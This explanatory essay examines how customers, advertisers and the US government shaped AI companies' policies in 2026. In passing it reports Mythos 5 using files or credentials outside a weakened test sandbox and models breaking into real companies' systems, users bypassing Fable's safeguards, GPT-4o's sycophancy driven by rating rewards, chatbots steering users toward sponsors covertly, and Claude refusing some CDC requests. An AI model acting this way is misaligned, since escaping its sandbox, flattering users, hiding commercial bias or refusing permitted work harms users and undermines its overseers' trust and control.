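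The split also depends on Fable's safeguards holding, because bypassing them gives a user something close to Mythos. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reports that users apparently did this shortly after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, so approved customers lost Mythos because of a weakness in Fable, the product for everyone else. The suspension was temporary, and newer versions are on sale.

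Anthropic created the safeguards because it was worried about misuse, not because buyers wanted them. Customers hindered by the safeguards gave it a reason to offer an exception, and without those customers it might have sold only Fable. The Mythos programme is therefore better evidence that buyers can influence exceptions to a usage policy (an AI company's rules on what customers may do with its models) than that they influence the policy itself.

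Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Some outside experts told Fried that much of this probably came from distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times and trains its own model on the answers. Most of these customers may therefore have been more a commercial threat than a danger to the public, but Anthropic still loses revenue when it closes their accounts.

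### Reliability or speed

Some observers think business customers will make AI safer because they reward reliability. Stratechery treats safety as a commercial advantage for Anthropic, and Anthropic told investors that businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules on safety and honesty. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and such companies could lose a lot if an AI agent misbehaves.

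Errors compound over long tasks, which supports this argument. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, that falls to 36 per cent. A customer who pays by the token also pays for the failed attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* reports that the best models' scores fell from about 97 per cent on one try to 86 per cent for consistency, which suggests that buyers still have reason to complain.

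The counterargument is that customers mainly pay for speed and autonomy. Claude Code became Anthropic's fastest-growing product by doing more of the work itself, and Sacra notes that spending grows with the number, length and complexity of the tasks customers hand over. An AI company therefore earns more when customers let agents run longer with fewer checks. Claude Code has a setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that turns off its permission prompts.

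Customers also switch quickly when a rival's model is better. Anthropic's sales grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on users' dislike of several Opus models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions Fable's data terms, but he does not list a rival being safer among the reasons.

Both sides are partly right, because "reliability" covers different things. Buyers care a great deal whether an agent deletes their files or leaks their data. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Customers wanted that improvement, but Anthropic had its own reasons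 too. It had disclosed that summer that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

Buyers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. A filter that stops strangers from asking about dangerous viruses doesn't benefit a software company, and it disrupts the company's work whenever it blocks a harmless request. Pressure to keep these safeguards has to come from governments, the public or the AI companies. These companies also have a financial motive to keep them. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that its liability for a catastrophe could exceed its insurance.

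## Advertising and purchases inside chatbots

Anthropic charges most business customers by the token, so heavier use brings in more money. Most of the more than 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week pay nothing, so heavier free use raises OpenAI's computing costs without bringing in fees. Advertising and commissions let OpenAI collect money from sellers instead.

Altman described ads as "a last resort" in May 2024, but by January 2026 he was saying that many people want to use a lot of AI and "don't want to pay", according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI's Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that as late as December 2025 he had stopped all work on advertising.

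In November 2026 ads were earning OpenAI about $2 billion a year, or only $1.70 for each weekly user. Its cheapest subscription, Go, costs $8 a month, so selling it to another 2% of those users would have earned as much. OpenAI evidently thought advertisers would be easier to find than the extra subscribers.

Without ads, ChatGPT would probably still have a free version, but with tighter limits. Free users can already switch off ads in return for fewer messages and no image generation, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. The free service also ran for three years on money from subscribers and investors before it carried ads, so advertisers seem to be paying for a larger free allowance rather than keeping the free version running.

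### From a test to 89 countries

OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appeared in a labelled box below an answer. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000.

| 2026 | Annualised ad revenue | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | over $100 million | over 600 | 1 |
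| Late August | $1 billion | about 20,000 | over 40 |
| October | not given | over 100,000 since launch | 89 |
| November, before Cyber Monday | $2 billion | not given | not given |
| Early December | $3 billion | not given | not given |

The March figures come from a Reuters report in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. OpenAI announced the August revenue in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October figures in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives an October total of 83 countries, but the 63 countries it reports for September plus the 26 additions make 89.

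The first and last revenue figures should be read with some caution. If 600 advertisers had each committed the $200,000 minimum, they would have spent $120 million, so the March figure may reflect how many companies wanted to try the ads rather than how well the ads worked. The $3 billion figure, from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year. OpenAI's finance chief put the rate before that day at $2 billion, about 4 per cent of the company's annualised revenue.

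In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or sales instead of views. OpenAI chooses between ads with what its guide *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It doesn't publish the formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by the chance of a click. If one shop bids $5 with a 2 per cent chance of a click and another bids $3 with a 4 per cent chance, the second wins, because its bid is worth an average of 12 cents per view and the first shop's is worth 10. The winner pays $2.50 a click, which is just enough to match the first shop's 10 cents per view.

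### The rules and how they changed

In January 2026, OpenAI published five principles for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Ads would serve its mission of spreading access to AI, ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, users would have control, and the company would not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI has since changed several of its working rules for ads, but not the principles.

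| | At launch | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in adults on Free and Go | Free and Go users, and some people who are not logged in |
| Health, law and money | No ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health | Ads allowed beside general questions, but not beside a user's own illness or serious money trouble |
| Regulated advertisers | Mostly excluded | Approved American health and financial firms, and licensed American lawyers |
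| Form | A box below the answer | Also pictures during image generation, and a test of chats with a seller's own agent |
| Political and sexual ads | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) records seven revisions between April and November. The April revision ended the general block on ads beside medical, legal and financial advice, two months after the ads launched. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the February announcement still includes the old rule.

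The same article reports a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking. It sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in July and got ads on 25.94 per cent of them, and on 28.69 per cent of the healthcare ones. The prompts were shopping questions rather than patients' descriptions of symptoms, so the test can't show whether the protection for personal health conversations works. About one ad in seven was no closer to its prompt than to a random one.

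Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, but OpenAI's ad system reads the conversation. It turns the chat into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to suggest candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If a user leaves personalisation on, the system can also use past chats and saved memories. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

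OpenAI relies on its age-prediction system to keep ads away from minors, so minors it mistakes for adults can still see them. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May American advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in. These visitors have no account history from which to estimate an age, so OpenAI shows them only ads suitable for all ages.

### Rivals

Microsoft put ads in its chatbot in 2023, well before OpenAI did. Google sells ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, but said in January 2026 that it had no plans for them in its Gemini app. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

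In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in a Super Bowl commercial. It gave up less revenue by doing so than OpenAI would have, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads in 2024 and later withdrew them, saying that users had to be able to trust its answers. The companies that have kept advertising mostly have very large free audiences, which suggests that the decision depends more on the number of non-paying users than on principle.

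### When software does the buying

OpenAI charged commissions on sales before it sold ads, but its commission business has grown more slowly. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Sellers paid a fee on each sale, reportedly 4 per cent for shops that use the Shopify platform. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled the feature back and let shops use their own checkouts.

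A rough calculation shows why ads won out over sales commissions. Suppose 100 people click through from a chatbot to a shop, and three of them spend $50 each. A 4 per cent commission would earn the chatbot company $6, while charging the shop $3 a click would earn it $300.

OpenAI's Dots, a newer agent that the company opened to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half. Because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, it will be tempted to let advertisers influence what Muse buys.

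An agent can simply use a customer's existing shop account, in which case the shop and the bank may be unable to tell that software placed the order. Payment companies want a more visible process, which in outline works like this:

1. The customer registers a card, and the card network replaces its number with a token, a stand-in number that only this agent can use.
2. The customer gives an instruction with limits, such as size 9 running shoes for under $100.
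3. The agent finds a pair, and the shop sends back a basket with the final price, including tax and delivery.
4. The customer approves the basket, often with a fingerprint. If the customer is away, the agent relies on a signed instruction given earlier.
5. The agent passes the shop a credential that works only for that shop and up to that amount.
6. The shop's processor sends it to the customer's bank, which checks for fraud and sufficient funds and approves or refuses the payment.

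CyberCash's Wallet had already kept card numbers from sellers in 1995. The new part is step 4, the evidence of what the customer wanted.

### Who pays for a mistake

Companies have proposed several standards for this process since 2025, and they overlap more than they compete.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What it adds | Disputed charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay, April 2025 | Mastercard | Tokens tied to a registered agent | Stay within the card network's system |
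| Agent Payments Protocol, September 2025 | Google, with more than 60 partners | Signed records of the instruction, basket and payment | Signed records serve as evidence |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, September 2025 | OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company | A common way for chatbots to place orders | The shop remains the seller and handles them |
| Trusted Agent Protocol, October 2025 | Visa | Signed messages that tell a shop which agent is visiting | Not its main purpose |
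| Universal Commerce Protocol, January 2026 | Google, Shopify and large retailers | One system from product search to order | The shop remains the seller and handles them |

Suppose the agent buys size 8 shoes. If the customer approved the basket, the mistake is at least partly the customer's, and the shop can treat it as an ordinary return. If the customer was away, Google's signed instruction would show that the agent got it wrong, but that wouldn't by itself make the agent's maker pay. Although the shop shipped what the agent ordered, it would still normally bear the loss if the bank reversed the card payment.

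American law doesn't settle the matter either. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who told an agent to shop gave it some authority, and courts will have to decide how much.

Shops therefore have reason to be wary of agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as a human visitor. Amazon is also buying ads in ChatGPT while blocking OpenAI's software from reading its website, according to *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers* (Scanlon, 2026). It apparently wants to reach ChatGPT's users but make the sales itself.

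Adult sites on the early web had paying customers before they developed ways to handle those customers' disputes. For AI agents, companies wrote at least five standards before many people were buying through them. Early buyers can hardly have influenced how those standards were designed, though they may still decide which ones survive.

### Attention or usefulness

In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google then built one of the largest advertising businesses in the world, and Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to do the same.

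When advertisers pay per view, a company earns more by keeping people talking, because more messages make room for more ads. Paying per click is better in this respect, since an ad that nobody wants earns nothing. But it creates a different problem, because a chatbot that recommends exactly the right product gives the user less reason to click on the ad below its answer.

Before OpenAI sold any ads, it released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively agreeable. The model praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

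In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Small groups of users liked the new model in tests. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway.

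The New York Times later reported that people in those trials had also been more likely to come back each day. OpenAI had reason to want daily use even without advertisers, since a user who returns daily may eventually subscribe. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can make its product worse by following its most convenient measures of success, but poor evidence that ads cause flattery. Advertising does strengthen the temptation to follow those measures, because it makes daily use more valuable.

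### Experiments on sponsored answers

Users noticed the flattery within days, but experiments suggest they would often miss a commercial bias. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an ebook to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. People using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2 per cent of the time. Most participants did not notice the steering, and adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect.

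In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads written into its answers, or one with labelled ads. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but considered the ads manipulative once they learned about them.

These experiments depend on a model that will favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by creating conflicts between a company's interests and the user's. Most models favoured the company in at least some cases. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much 83 per cent of the time. When the user was trying to buy something else, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94 per cent of the time. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

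These experiments did not test ChatGPT's actual ads, which appear outside the answer and come from a separate system. They show what that separation prevents, and they suggest that it matters much more than labelling the ads. The most important recent change may therefore be Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September and described in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. They let a user who clicks an ad talk to the seller's own agent. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and other content. The user has chosen to talk to a seller, as in a shop, but the conversation looks much like the earlier one with ChatGPT.

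### Which rules will last

Advertising itself is probably the hardest thing to reverse. More than 100,000 businesses have advertised in ChatGPT, and to remove the ads OpenAI would have to cut the free allowance or find $2 billion a year elsewhere. Perplexity could drop its ads easily because they had earned so little.

Limits on topics are the easiest to change, as the April revision showed, and each category OpenAI opens brings in advertisers who will object if OpenAI closes it again. The ban on showing ads to minors looks firmer, because lawsuits and new laws on chatbots and children make it risky to abandon, and OpenAI needs its estimates of users' ages for other purposes.

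If shops and agents settle on one or two of the payment standards, the network effect could make those standards very hard to replace. The standards also tend to leave the loss with the seller, and this may persist because it comes from card rules much older than the agents.

Ad labels have legal support in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission told search engines in 2002 to identify paid results. The separation of ads from answers depends mostly on a promise, which OpenAI has repeated in every country where it sells ads. Breaking it would give Anthropic material for another commercial, but outsiders would struggle to detect a gradual change. When researchers in the ebook experiment told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, fewer than one in ten participants could tell.

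## Government and military customers of AI companies

Advertisers accept OpenAI's rules or spend their money elsewhere. The American military negotiates an AI company's usage policy directly, and it belongs to a government that can also restrict the company's dealings with everyone else. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions that the Department of Defense wanted removed. The government then tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and from every military contractor. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and the court papers use that name.)

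### What the contracts are worth

In summer 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it could bring in at most an average of $100 million a year, or about 2 per cent of the company's 2025 sales. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning $100 million in little more than half a day. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered civilian agencies a year's use of their products for $1, which suggests that they cared more about becoming the government's supplier than about immediate income.

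These figures leave out what intelligence agencies pay, which is mostly secret, and what military contractors spend, which may be much more. Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company asking for a court's protection has reason to estimate high. But even $2 billion would be twenty times the most its agreement with the government could pay in a year, so the government's strength as a customer came mainly from its influence over other customers.

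### How the rules on military use changed

The companies had begun to loosen their rules before they signed those agreements.

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until January 2024, banned "military and warfare" uses and weapons development | Bans using its services to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", with no general ban on military use |
| Google | From 2018, listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that breaks international norms | Since February 2025, has no such list, and promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
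| Anthropic | From June 2024, let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, but banned weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations | By January 2026, also let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" |

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use seventeen months before its defence agreement, and Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue five months before its own agreement. The prospect of defence work may have influenced both companies, but neither was responding to a contract it already had. OpenAI said its old wording had made it unclear whether some useful work was allowed, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

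Google wrote its list of prohibited AI uses after thousands of employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon project that used its software to analyse drone footage. No law or contract required Google to keep the list, and it lasted less than seven years.

Anthropic's changes are the most closely tied to customers, because it wrote them as exceptions for particular agencies and kept its general policy for everyone else. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had no exception, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

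### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's restrictions on its use did not seem to worry the US Department of Defense at first. The department cleared the company for top-secret work after eighteen months of vetting, with the restrictions in place.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

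Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to letting Claude control weapons because he did not think it was reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some records about Americans without a warrant, and software that combines millions of them could build a profile of almost anyone.

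Both restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could complain or sue if the department broke them, but it could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping Claude.

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from its systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to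 national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

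Agencies complied quickly, and the Treasury stopped using Claude within a week. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about dealing with it. Yet on 4 March, the day the formal notice arrived, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government communications, had reportedly begun to use the model.

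### Two laws and two courts

The department had applied the label under two laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 (military procurement law) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
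| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the label and the wider bans | 8 April: left the label in force during the case |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label and wider bans unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by two votes to one |

In April the Washington court weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The San Francisco court had already blocked Hegseth's order to contractors, the part that could have cost Anthropic billions. That probably made the remaining harm look smaller.

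Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the different definitions. The Washington majority had "no quarrel" with the other court's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a website that covers AI. But the judges also disagreed about what the evidence showed.

One technical dispute was whether Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Michael had warned of this risk in a four-page memo, the department's only written analysis. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The Washington majority relied instead on future versions, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new model through training and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain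 trapped in amber". In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the department tests every new model before using it.

Testing would probably catch a model that refused ordinary military requests, though it might miss a rare or hidden fault. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. This risk is a good reason to test every supplier's models carefully, though it does much less to justify excluding only Anthropic.

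The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. The Washington majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public support of AI regulation. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology, and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also concluded from a government filing that Anthropic could not have escaped the label by accepting the department's terms. If she read the filing correctly, the Washington majority's explanation is hard to defend.

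The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent she argued that the 2018 law covers deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

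The label under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not answered by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

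### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may decline the government's business. But he argues that a company can't build itself into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

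Two incidents make this more than a theoretical worry. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions, a delay no commander would want. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

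Anthropic accepted much of the principle. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He held that a manufacturer knows best where its product fails and may decline to sell it for those uses.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not justify the rest of Hegseth's order. Taken literally, his post would have stopped a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll.

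The argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. "All lawful uses" is a democratic limit only to the extent that legislators have considered the use in question, and Anthropic complained that they had not. Congress voted on neither Anthropic's policy nor the department's contract clause, though it could settle the matter for every supplier by passing a law.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

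The department's other suppliers gave it broader terms. xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban. The agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in its own cloud, with its own safety filters and some of its security-cleared staff involved. After public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance within days.

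Google followed in April with a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported. The agreement stated that the system was not intended for surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but the two companies' terms do differ. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on law and on department policy, which the department can rewrite, while Anthropic's would have stayed the same if the policy changed. Since the department accepted wording on both subjects from OpenAI, it seems to have objected less to the limits than to a supplier setting them independently.

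Contract money had little effect on Anthropic, which gave up its agreement rather than its two restrictions. The department used its legal power to remove Claude from military systems, but that did not change Anthropic's policy either. The department got the terms it wanted mainly because it had other suppliers. Anthropic's punishment may have made those suppliers more willing to agree, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. But xAI had agreed before the ban, and OpenAI was already negotiating.

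### The request to pause cryptography research

The government approached the AI companies differently over encryption. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, so a model that is very good at mathematics might find a shortcut.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government that they were making faster progress in cryptography than they had expected. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei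 also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop attacks. They would not publish their methods.

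The companies announced no pause. They justified the research as a way to give defenders time to act and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Restricting access resembles the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted, so the companies may have partly granted its request. But they also had their own reasons for caution. Faisal cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The NSA made its request around the same time, and it isn't clear which came first.

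Anthropic had also been deciding what to publish based on how dangerous it would be. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use. Researchers often keep a flaw in a working system secret until people can fix it, so the companies might have withheld their later findings even if no one had asked them to.

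Contract money seems to have played no part. The NSA had reportedly become a Mythos customer in April, but none of the reports suggests that it threatened to stop buying. There is also no sign of a legal order. The nearest thing to a formal commitment was the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety promises that six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, invoked the Accord on the day of the joint statement.

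The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed AI companies what the government could do. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares its private scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources, so the extent of this scrutiny is hard to judge. If he is right, companies would find a request from the NSA almost as hard to refuse as an order.

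Legal power in the background therefore probably mattered more than money, though the companies' alarm may have mattered as much as either. They took the problem to the government, and they wanted the NSA's public call for everyone to adopt newer encryption, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.
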